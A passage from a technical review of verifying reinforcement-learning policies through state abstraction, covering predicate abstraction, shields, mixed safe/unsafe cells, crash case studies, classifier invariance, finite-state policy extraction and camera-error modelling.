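The shape of the cells also matters. In one test, a paddle must keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular cells, the upper bound on the probability of failure was 0.63. With octagonal cells it was 0, which proves that the policy never fails in those 20 steps. Within a three-hour limit, the method could check only seven steps of a car-following task and six steps of a pendulum task. Most of this time went into building the model.

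In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train the randomized policy on cells instead. The network then gives one set of probabilities for the whole cell, which the checker can get by running the network once. In their experiments, this produced tighter bounds over longer periods than the best previous method, with less computation.

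### Coarsening only the checker's model

All the methods that train on cells require a new network, but *predicate abstraction* leaves the existing one unchanged because it is a form of model abstraction. A predicate is a statement about the state that is either true or false, such as "the temperature is below 18" or "x is at most y". Two states belong to the same abstract state if each chosen predicate is true in both or false in both.

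*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applies predicate abstraction to neural policies. For each possible transition between two cells, the tool checks whether some state in the first cell makes the network choose an action that leads to the second. Each check is an instance of the hard verification problem for ordinary networks, but it covers only one decision. Bounded model checking, a rival method, encodes a whole run in a single query with one copy of the network per step, so the query soon becomes too large.

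If there are too few predicates, each cell covers a large region and every query about the network takes a lot of computation, but adding too many creates far more cells to check. In the 2022 paper, the researchers chose the predicates by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice with CEGAR, starting with no predicates.

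When a network receives exact states, checking it on an abstract model can produce a kind of spurious counterexample that cannot occur in Trainify. Suppose idling cools a room by two degrees, and a network that receives the exact temperature heats at 18 degrees but idles at 19. If a cell covers 18 to 22 degrees, the model has a transition from this cell to "cold", because a room at 19 will drop to 17. A counterexample might bring the room to 18 degrees and then follow this transition. Idling at 18 would make the room cold, but the network would heat instead. In Trainify the network takes the same action throughout a cell, so false alarms can come only from the model's approximation of the physics.

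The tool can remove such a counterexample by adding predicates that separate 18 degrees from every other temperature, or only from 19, where the network does idle. It replays only one possible run per counterexample, which takes little computation but can miss a real failure in that round. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still always reaches the right answer eventually. Their systems have finitely many states because every variable is a whole number within fixed limits. In their experiments, no other method proved any policy safe, although the established model checker nuXmv was sometimes better at finding unsafe runs.

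Predicate abstraction leaves the network's inputs exact, so it does not reduce reward and can be used on a policy that someone else trained. But the checker needs access to the network's weights. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists this as a limitation, along with the need for a formal model of the task and the fact that many of the method's optimizations work only for ReLU networks. Trainify also needs a model of the task, but not the weights.

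### The state of closed-loop checking

In a July 2026 survey of methods for checking policies after training, Marzari and colleagues find that tools for checking single decisions are the most mature. Checks of whole runs still scale poorly because the number of states grows quickly, and researchers have no standard benchmarks for comparing them. Most methods also assume that the system's equations are known or closely approximated, but real systems face disturbances and change over time.

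Policies with memory are an open problem. Their actions can depend on the network's internal state as well as its current input, so a checker has to work out which internal states real histories can produce. Existing methods usually include many states that cannot occur, which leads to more spurious counterexamples. Marzari and colleagues also count Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, among the unsolved cases. Transformers take histories of varying length as input and, unlike ReLU networks, are not piecewise linear.

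## When one group of inputs contains both safe and dangerous cases

The closed-loop checks in Trainify and in predicate abstraction cover every state in a cell. This matters when a cell contains both safe and dangerous states, because a check that omits the dangerous ones can pass a system that causes accidents.

### When a coarse input is enough

Clarke and colleagues give a condition under which a tester can judge a specification from coarse inputs. The specification is built from basic statements, such as "the light is red". A basic statement *respects* the coarsening map q if, for each cell, it is true of all the states in the cell or of none. Their traffic light model merges green and yellow into "go". "The light is red" respects this merging, but "the light is yellow" does not, because it is true of only one of the two merged states. They prove that if every basic statement respects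 q and the specification concerns all runs, then the real system satisfies the specification whenever the merged model does.

The condition is simpler for a single decision. The system takes the same action throughout a cell, so one test is enough if that action is acceptable everywhere in the cell or nowhere in it. If the action is acceptable in only part of the cell, a "pass" is wrong for the dangerous situations and a "fail" is wrong for the safe ones.

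A mixed cell can cause trouble in three ways. There may be no action that is safe throughout the cell. The tester may try one point where the action works and miss another where it fails. Or the specification may be written in terms too coarse to describe the danger, so the system passes even a complete check.

In collision avoidance, a cell can have no safe action. Suppose a cell covers every intruder from 100 feet above the ownship to 100 feet below it. Climbing moves the ownship away from the lower intruders but toward the higher ones, and descending does the opposite. As with the thermostat's "fine" cell, more training cannot solve this problem.

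*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for finding such cells. It starts with the cells that lie entirely within the allowed states. It then removes every cell where no single action takes all of the cell's points into the remaining cells, and repeats this until there are no more cells to remove. The cells that are left form a *shield*, which lets a learned policy choose freely among the actions that keep the system inside these cells.

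### A car that brakes too late

Suppose a car is traveling at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. Its controller receives the distance to the obstacle only as a 10-meter cell, and it starts to brake when it receives the cell from 36 to 46 meters. If the controller takes a reading every half second, the car covers 10 meters between readings, so it may be anywhere in that cell when it starts to brake.

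A tester who tries the midpoint, 41 meters, sees the car stop with a meter to spare and passes the policy. But a car that starts to brake at 37 meters hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s (20 km/h).

A worst-case check uses the nearest point, 36 meters, and so rejects braking for the whole cell. The controller then has to brake in the previous cell, from 46 to 56 meters, and may stop as much as 16 meters short of the obstacle. If the original cell is split at 41 meters, braking always works in the far half, but the near half is still mixed. Further halving leaves a mixed cell from 38.5 to 41 meters, then from 39.75 to 41, and so on. The mixed cell keeps shrinking but never disappears, because no cut falls exactly at the stopping distance of 40 meters. A designer who knows that distance can put a boundary there and remove the mixed cell in one step.

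That boundary works only at 20 m/s. If the controller also receives the speed in coarse form, as "18 to 22 m/s", the stopping distance can be anything from 32.4 to 48.4 meters. The line between safe and unsafe states is a curve, and some rectangular cells will always straddle it. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) changes the coordinates before drawing the grid. In extreme cases, this allows a simple grid to work where no grid in the original coordinates would. For the car, a good coordinate is the distance minus v²/10, which is the gap that would remain after stopping. A single boundary at zero separates the safe states from the unsafe ones. Braking also leaves this number unchanged, because the distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount.

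### Testing a few points in each cell

Testers often check only some points because calculating where every state in a cell might lead can be very slow or even impossible. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two approaches on a bouncing ball. Every tenth of a second, a player decides whether to hit the ball, but a hit works only if the ball is at least four meters up. Each bounce removes a random 3 to 15 percent of the ball's speed, and the ball must never come to rest. They built shields by simulating the ball from evenly spaced points in each cell, then had a player who chose randomly among the permitted actions play up to a million games. They also built shields with JuliaReach, a tool that computes a region containing every state the ball can reach.

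| Cells | Check | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million | 4 points per cell | 2 min | Unsafe run found |
| 0.9 million | 16 points per cell | 2 min | No unsafe run found |
| 3.6 million | 16 points per cell | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, longer time step | 24.5 h | Starting state rejected |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, shorter time step | 41 h | Proved safe |

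Testing 16 points worked well here and took less than a hundredth of the time the proof did. But even after a million games without a failure, the true failure rate could still be a few in a million. Testing more points can also change the result in ways that are hard to interpret. For a voltage converter on a coarse grid, the method accepted the starting state with two points per dimension and rejected it with three. The shield built with two points produced no unsafe run in testing, so the rejection may have been a false alarm.

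Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, turned the method into an automatic tool. It still tests sample points, and they acknowledge that it can miss rare behavior. To save computation, users can also leave variables out of the grid, and the tool fixes each omitted variable at its starting value. They warn that omitting the wrong variable can make the shield unsound. For example, if the designer of the braking car leaves out the road surface and the starting value is "dry", the tool checks every cell as if the road were dry. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 80 meters to stop. They recommend omitting a variable only if it always has the same value when the policy acts, or if it merely tracks performance.

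### Dangers that coarse terms cannot express

In March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software sorted every object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted each object's path partly from the typical goal of its class. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. The software treated "other" objects as stationary, and it assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. The board's investigators wrote, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2019), that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

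The planning software could have passed a test of the rule "never drive into the predicted path of an object" for every class while the woman was still in danger, because the predictions were wrong. To find the problem, the tester would have needed a rule about where people actually walk, and the software had no class for someone crossing between intersections with a bicycle.

Besides the classes, the human operator contributed to the crash: the operator's job was to take over in an emergency, but they were looking down and away from the road until about a second before the impact.

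### Merging states that earn the same reward

Merging by reward also creates mixed cells, as it did for the thermostat with the blocked flue. Designers often deliberately leave safety out of the reward. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, a separate cost function marks unsafe steps, and the policy must keep the expected total cost below a limit. Bisimulation compares only rewards and transitions, so it can merge states with different costs.

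Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two equally long corridors. It collides with someone on 1 percent of trips through the quiet corridor and on 9 percent of trips through the busy one. If collisions do not affect the reward, bisimulation can merge the corridors with no loss. If the corridors are weighted equally, the merged model has a collision rate of 5 percent, so it meets a limit of 6 percent even if the real robot always takes the busy corridor.

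A designer can avoid mixing safe and dangerous states by treating the safety cost as a second reward and merging only states that match in both, but this leaves more groups to check. If the total safety cost of each run is limited, the state needs still more detail. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state. For example, a robot that is allowed to bump into people three times starts with a budget of 3 and subtracts 1 after each bump. The robot can then be more careful when its budget reaches 0, but the tester has four times as many cases to check.

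Including a penalty in the reward is less reliable. In the ball game and four other tasks, Brorholt and colleagues found that larger penalties reduced unsafe behavior but did not guarantee safety. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes an agent that had to cross a grid without entering water. It learned to give low values to all states, risky or not, and soon only moved back and forth between two squares. When the agent also received its distance to the nearest water, it explored much more of the grid. Merging states by the values it learned without that distance would have put risky and less risky squares together.

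### Why the past starts to matter

*Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) uses the term *perceptual aliasing* for situations in which an agent cannot always choose the right action from what it perceives. Merging states can cause this even if the original process is Markov. When the agent observes only which cell it is in, its earlier observations may help it work out where in the cell it is.

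Suppose the braking car takes a reading every tenth of a second, still travels at 20 m/s, and must decide whether to brake or swerve. It moves two meters between readings. When it first receives the cell "36 to 46 meters", it is 44 to 46 meters away. At the third reading in that cell it is 40 to 42 meters away and can still brake, but at the fourth it is 38 to 40 meters away and has to swerve. The coarse input is the same each time, but the right action depends on how many times the car has already received it.

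The Uber software kept a history of each object's movements, but discarded it whenever the object's class changed. In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, the woman's class changed repeatedly between vehicle, other and bicycle. After most of these changes, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. With 3.9 seconds left, the car was 74 meters away from her and moving at 20 m/s. It could have stopped in about 42 meters within the software's limits on braking. The software did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

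In the early 1990s, researchers proposed two remedies for aliasing. One is to detect and avoid the states where it occurs, which rules out some useful routes. The other is to give the agent a short-term memory, which adds cases to check.

Aliasing can also disrupt learning. *Uncertainty Maximization in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) explains that inconsistent states can create false peaks in an agent's value estimates and lead it away from the best policy. By contrast, the thesis *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds many abstractions that break the Markov assumption but reduce the agent's performance only slightly if it treats them as Markov anyway. But a small average loss can still include a rare disaster. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trains networks to produce Markov abstractions, notes that such training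 usually succeeds only approximately. It advises designers of safety-critical systems to make sure those systems can cope when the Markov assumption fails.

*Bad Habits* (2023) argues that grouping states according to an agent's current policy can work on the agent's usual paths and fail elsewhere. For example, a robot that always enters a room through the same door may learn to ignore which way it is facing. If someone then puts it down in the middle of the room, it needs that information.

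### Evidence from image classifiers

An image classifier has cells even if nobody designs them, because many different images produce the same output. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for mixed cells among these. Most research on adversarial examples concerns tiny changes that a person would hardly notice but that alter a network's output. Jacobsen and colleagues instead studied changes that alter what the image shows but leave the output the same, a failure they call *excessive invariance*.

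Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can also run backward. It outputs a score for each class and a much longer list of leftover numbers that are not used for classification. They combined the scores of one photograph with the leftover numbers of another and ran the network backward to produce a new image. The new images looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photo collection. The network was about as accurate as several conventional ones, and a different search found the same failure in a conventional network. They trace the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest of the evidence.

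Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that making a classifier robust to small changes can make this problem worse. They tested a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a simple standard dataset. For 87 percent of the test images, a proof guaranteed that the network would still give the correct label if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered digits within this limit and asked 40 people to label them.

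The network agreed with people on 63 percent of the 100 images altered automatically, but on only 12 percent of the 50 altered by hand. The proof was correct, but the right answer in it was the original label, and many of the changes had turned one digit into another. Every robust network tested agreed with people less often on such images than an ordinary network did.

A better measure of similarity between images would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always matches human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that a network can be relatively robust to both kinds of altered image when it is trained on both at the same time. It also reports that the earlier algorithm for altering images often labeled them wrongly, so people had to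 supply the labels.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested input rounding as a defense against small changes in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. They rounded the brightness of each pixel, or of each of its colors, to a few levels, then attacked the networks with methods that took the rounding into account. The table gives results for ordinary networks that had not been trained on rounded images. CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Attack strength varied between datasets, so the figures are comparable only within each dataset.

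| Images | Levels | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 256 (no rounding) | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | 2 | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 (no rounding) | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 83.7% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 38.3% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet | 256 (no rounding) | 94.5% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 88.1% | 30.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 50.8% | 24.4% |

Rounding works on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white, so a small change seldom moves one across the boundary. Pixels in photographs take many different values, so many lie near a boundary wherever the designer puts it. Wider cells leave fewer pixels near a boundary but merge different images. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with images of a single pixel, where one class has values near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes into 1, so no classifier can tell them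 apart.

Retraining the CIFAR-10 network on images rounded to two levels raised its accuracy to 80.4 percent without an attack and 46.4 percent under attack. But rounding added little to networks that had already been trained on attacked images. Choosing the levels to fit each dataset did not solve the problem for photographs either.

More recent research on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, finds that important differences between images can be lost at two points. Sometimes the encoder gives clearly different images nearly the same code, as *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found for the widely used encoder CLIP. Other times the encoder records the difference but the answer does not reflect it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes models that call a blue banana yellow although their internal activity distinguishes the two colors almost as strongly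 as when they answer correctly. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one model's answers hardly responded to a change in the image. A simple classifier could detect the change from the encoders of six models with 72 to 79 percent accuracy, but the models' top answer changed in only 2 to 11 percent of cases. A more detailed input would not fix these errors, because the later parts of the model do not use detail they already receive.

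### Remedies and their costs

A designer can label each mixed cell unsafe. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) requires that every unsafe state the agent has encountered belong to an abstract state labeled unsafe, even if some safe states get the same label. These labels don't protect against dangers the agent has not yet encountered. Labeling mixed cells unsafe can also rule out safe choices. In the braking example, this rule forbids waiting until the 36-to-46-meter cell, although braking works in six of its ten meters. In the ball game, JuliaReach's conservative results with the longer time step ruled out the starting state, which left no usable shield.

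Refinement recovers some of the lost opportunity but takes more computation. When Brorholt and colleagues halved the width of the ball game's cells, the number of cells quadrupled, and the time for the 16-point check rose from 2 to 19 minutes. Smaller cells do not always lead to a clear answer. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) constructs a system for which the lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a goal stay more than 0.9 apart, however small the cells become. Refinement also works only on variables that the model includes, so dividing distance more finely will not separate wet roads from dry ones.

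Another option is to take a cautious default action whenever the situation is unclear, but that single action may be wrong for some of the situations it covers. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The driverless car braked but still struck the pedestrian. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between stopping in place and pulling over out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. It wrongly classed this one as a side collision, so the car pulled over and dragged the pedestrian forward.

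Pulling over is sensible after many collisions because it clears the road, and staying still can be dangerous, for instance on a railroad crossing. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay still in a case like this one. Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so such cases are hard to find by test driving.

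A separate monitor can instead watch the detailed input and override the policy. For the braking car, it could continuously compare the exact distance with v²/10 and brake before the two become equal. A tester can verify this rule with algebra, without enumerating cells. But if the monitor has to recognize pedestrians in camera images, it will probably be a neural network and as hard to check as the system it guards.

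Monitors also raise false alarms, so designers may weaken them. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to verify the hazard or let the operator take over, because the company worried about unnecessary extreme maneuvers. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians, but it was designed to switch off while Uber's software was driving.

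Overriding a finished policy can also reduce performance. In a car-following task, Brorholt and colleagues found that a policy trained with a shield had a cost 39 percent lower than one that received the shield only after training. A monitor must also act early enough. If it first detects the obstacle at 37 meters, it can only reduce the speed of the crash, even with perfect information.

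## Discrete codes and symbols for agents that see images

Rounding is enough to coarsen a distance or a speed, but an agent that works from images needs an encoder that learns to turn each image into a short code or a list of objects. A network with memory poses a similar problem because it usually stores its past as a list of continuous numbers, and a tester cannot check every possible value.

### Turning a recurrent network into a finite-state machine

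At each step, a recurrent network extracts features from the current image, uses them to update a memory carried over from the previous step, and chooses an action. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) convert such networks into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite number of memory states, each with one action attached, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input symbol. For example, a thermostat could have the states "heating" and "idling". It would heat until the input is "hot", then idle until the input is "cold". When the input is "fine", its action would depend on its current state.

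The conversion has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary recurrent network. Koul and colleagues could not train a good discrete version from scratch on Atari video games.
2. Run the network and record its image features and memories. Train one autoencoder on each. An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Here, every number in the code is rounded to −1, 0 or 1, which makes the autoencoder a *quantized bottleneck network*.
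3. Insert both autoencoders into the original network, so that all features and memories have to pass through the codes. If the score drops, train the combined network further to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run the combined network, list every code that occurs, and record which code follows which.
5. Merge memory states that always lead to the same behavior, and merge input symbols that always have the same effect.

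A memory code with 64 numbers has 3^64 possible values, or about 3 × 10^30, but the networks used very few of them. One Pong run produced 373 memory codes and 372 image codes, which merging reduced to 3 states and 10 symbols. The ranges in the table cover four choices of code length.

| Game | Original score | Score with codes | Memory states | Input symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
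| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The small machines made it easier to see facts about the policies that are hard to notice by watching them play. The Pong policy does not use its memory, since each symbol leads to the same action whatever the previous state. The Bowling policy does not use the screen, and instead plays a fixed opening sequence and then repeats a loop of actions. This works because the games in the experiment were deterministic, and it would probably fail if the game varied between runs.

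Conversion cut the policy's Breakout score almost in half. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The autoencoders reconstructed this rare situation poorly, so the converted policy never pressed the button and the game timed out. Similar errors could occur in dangerous situations, which are usually rare in the training data too.

Koul and colleagues also tried the method on a small artificial task whose smallest correct machine they knew, and the method recovered that machine in 11 of 12 runs. Nobody knows the correct machine for Atari. The extracted table lists only the transitions that occurred during the recorded runs, so it can't show what the network would do with an image that produces a new code.

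*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses the same kind of bottleneck to extract controllers that a tool can check against specifications about whole runs. If the memory code has three numbers, each with three possible values, the controller has at most 27 memory states. But checking the controller in closed loop also requires a finite model of the environment, which designers often lack.

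### Learning a finite model along with the codes

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, learn the missing model from data. They start with a policy trained by any method, in an environment whose equations may be unknown. From recordings of that policy, they train an encoder that turns each state into a string of bits, a model of which codes and rewards follow each action, and a new policy that acts on the codes alone. Strings of 9 to 16 bits give 512 to 65,536 codes, few enough for a model checker to calculate, for example, the probability that the new policy fails in the learned model.

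This probability is useful only if the model resembles the real environment. Delgrange and colleagues measure the mismatch with two averages, both taken over the situations that the new policy encounters when it runs in the real environment:

- The *reward loss* is the average difference between the real reward and the model's reward.
- The *transition loss*, L, is the average difference between the real probabilities of the next code and the model's. If the next code is really A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, but the model has 0.6 and 0.4, the difference is 0.1.

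For the probability of failure, only the transition loss matters. On average, the real probability and the model's differ by at most

γL / (1 − γ).

Here the probability of a failure t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. As in the bounds on lost reward, the discounted errors of all future steps add up.

Nobody knows the real transition probabilities, so the designer has to estimate L from samples. The new policy runs in the real environment. After each step, a program looks up the probability p that the model had assigned to the code that actually came next. The average of 1 − p over the run estimates an upper limit on L. To get within ε of this limit with probability at least 1 − δ, the run needs

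ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. In the experiments, ε was 0.01 and δ was 0.005, which requires about 33,400 steps.

The estimate can be far too high when the environment is random. Suppose a fair coin flip determines which of two codes comes next, and the model correctly gives each a probability of 0.5. The true loss is 0, but 1 − p is 0.5 at every step, so the estimate is 0.5.

The 2021 method was also hard to train. The encoder tended to collapse, giving nearly all states the same code. In one cart-pole run, only two codes remained in use. The model predicted each bit of the next code separately, which can produce impossible combinations. For example, if the agent reaches the goal half the time and an unsafe state the other half, separate predictions assign probability 1/4 to being in both at once.

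*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) predicts each bit from the bits before it and trains the system to reduce the two losses directly. The Wasserstein distance in its name is the measure of shifted probability also used in bisimulation metrics. The new version trained up to ten times faster, and its policies performed as well as the originals. The table shows its results for γ = 0.99. Acrobot is a pendulum with two links, and lunar lander is a simulated spacecraft. The last column applies the formula above to the measured losses.

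| Task | State variables | Codes | Transition loss | Failure probability in the model | Bound on its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in any of the five tasks. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 at this discount factor would require a transition loss under about 0.0005, and measuring a loss that small to within 0.0001 would take more than 300 million steps. The model's failure probabilities may still be close to the truth, but the theorem does not establish this.

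The bound is also an average, so it constrains behavior in rare states only weakly. A second formula limits how much behavior can differ between two particular states with the same code. It multiplies the bound by 1/p + 1/p′, where p and p′ are how often the policy visits each state. If each state accounts for one step in a thousand, the bound grows by a factor of 2,000, so a mixed cell whose dangerous states are rare could easily go undetected.

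These experiments used between two and eight measured variables rather than images. The method also assumes that someone supplies correct labels for important conditions, such as "the pole has fallen", and copies them into the code. A simple formula gives the label when the measurements are exact, but with a camera, another network might have to recognize that the pole has fallen, and that network's errors would not appear in either loss.

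### Playing from a list of objects

The bits in a learned code have no names, so a person cannot easily tell what they represent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead build Atari agents that choose actions from named objects and the relations between them. They call the design a *successive concept bottleneck agent*. It has four parts:

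1. An extractor turns recent frames of the game into a list of objects, with properties such as type, position, size and color.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these quantities.
4. An algorithm converts the trained network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in an action.

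In a skiing game, one agent that used a decision tree moved right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag was more than 15 pixels. The positions can take many values, but the tree compares them with a limited number of thresholds, so it divides all possible object lists into finitely many cells with one action each. A person can follow the comparisons that lead to any action.

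In experiments on nine games, people chose which objects and relations the agents could use and, in some games, added rewards. These agents scored about as well as conventional image-based networks, or better, in every game except Boxing, where they scored 69 and the conventional networks scored 90. In Pong, the agents averaged 17.5 points and the conventional networks averaged 16.4.

### The Pong agent that followed the wrong object

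In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of an agent that had received the full object list and found that it mostly ignored the ball. The agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's. They found that this worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so the paddle and ball are at almost the same height. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the two heights was 99.6 percent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable signal.

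To confirm the fault, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The ball moved as before, so an agent that tracked it should have played equally well. Instead, the scores of both the agents with object lists and the conventional networks fell to the level of random play. A common method for explaining image-based networks, which maps the parts of an image that influence a decision, had not revealed the problem. Its maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed sensible.

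Removing the opponent from the object list and retraining fixed the problem. The new agent could not use the opponent's position, so it had to learn from the ball. It played well whether or not the opponent was visible, and its average score in the normal game was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before. The coarser input improved the policy by removing information that had let the earlier agent succeed for the wrong reason.

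Names were essential for finding this fault. The Pong machine that Koul and colleagues extracted is even smaller, with only ten input symbols, and it gets a perfect score. But the symbols are unlabeled, so its table does not show whether a symbol means that the ball is high or that the opponent's paddle is high. A tester would have to examine the images behind each symbol or change the game, as Delfosse and colleagues did.

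Removing an object does not help when the reward is wrong. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive young kangaroo, but agents learned to stay on the lowest floor and punch monkeys because that earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for moving toward the young kangaroo.

In these experiments, the extractor read the objects from the game's internal memory, so the lists were almost perfect. In a separate test, Delfosse and colleagues randomly left out 5 percent of the objects and added errors of about three pixels to the positions. Agents that used a neural network rather than a decision tree still learned to play about as well as before in every game but Kangaroo. However, an agent can adapt to random errors during training more easily than to an extractor that always misses the same kind of object. Object lists also leave out some information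 an agent needs, such as the walls of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Measuring the errors of a runway camera

For all three designs, a proof about the symbols applies to the real situation only if the encoder produces the correct symbols. Someone has to prove that it does, or at least measure its error rate.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, took the second approach with an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the center line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image and estimates the plane's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates:

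1. They divided positions within 8 meters of the line into five zones, and headings within 35 degrees of straight into three.
2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and headings, and counted how often it reported each zone.
3. They converted the counts into probabilities.
4. They combined these with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft. PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilities, then calculated the chance that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees within a given number of steps.

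TaxiNet reported the correct position zone for 62.4 percent of the images and the correct heading for 70.0 percent. The heading errors were uneven:

| True heading | Reported as left | Reported as straight | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

In the model, such errors can lead to failure even when the controller follows its rules. Suppose the plane is on the line and heading straight, but TaxiNet classifies it as heading left. The controller then turns it right. If TaxiNet makes the same classification at the next step and still places the plane on the line, the controller turns it further right and the angle exceeds the 35-degree limit. Multiplying the model's probabilities gives about a 27 percent chance of a right turn at the first step and about a 1 percent chance of exceeding the limit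 by the second, though these figures are for a very simplified aircraft.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks the values of certain units inside TaxiNet for patterns that often accompany errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another one, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. The guard rejected 17.9 percent of the images. Accuracy on the rest rose to 65.8 percent for position and 76 percent for heading. In the model, the guard reduces the chance of exceeding the angle limit by the second step from about 1 percent to 0.4 percent.

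PRISM needed less than a tenth of a second to analyze the model for up to 30 steps, because the model's size depends on the number of zones and not on the size of the network. But the error rates in the model are only estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure. This was so slow that they could not get beyond four steps in two hours. TaxiNet did not report "right" for any of the 2,101 test images in which the plane was heading left, so the model treats this error as impossible, although its true rate could be as high as about 0.14 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

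### Errors that last

In the TaxiNet model, each estimate depends only on the plane's true position and heading at that moment, not on earlier errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the related assumptions that the test images are independent samples from operating conditions and that those conditions stay the same over time.

Real camera errors often have causes that last from one image to the next. According to the table, TaxiNet misreports a straight heading as "left" 30.4 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.304^5, or about 0.3 percent. But if a shadow across the taxiway causes the error, all five images may show the same shadow, and the chance could be close to 30 percent. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the second is much more dangerous because the controller keeps turning the plane the same way.

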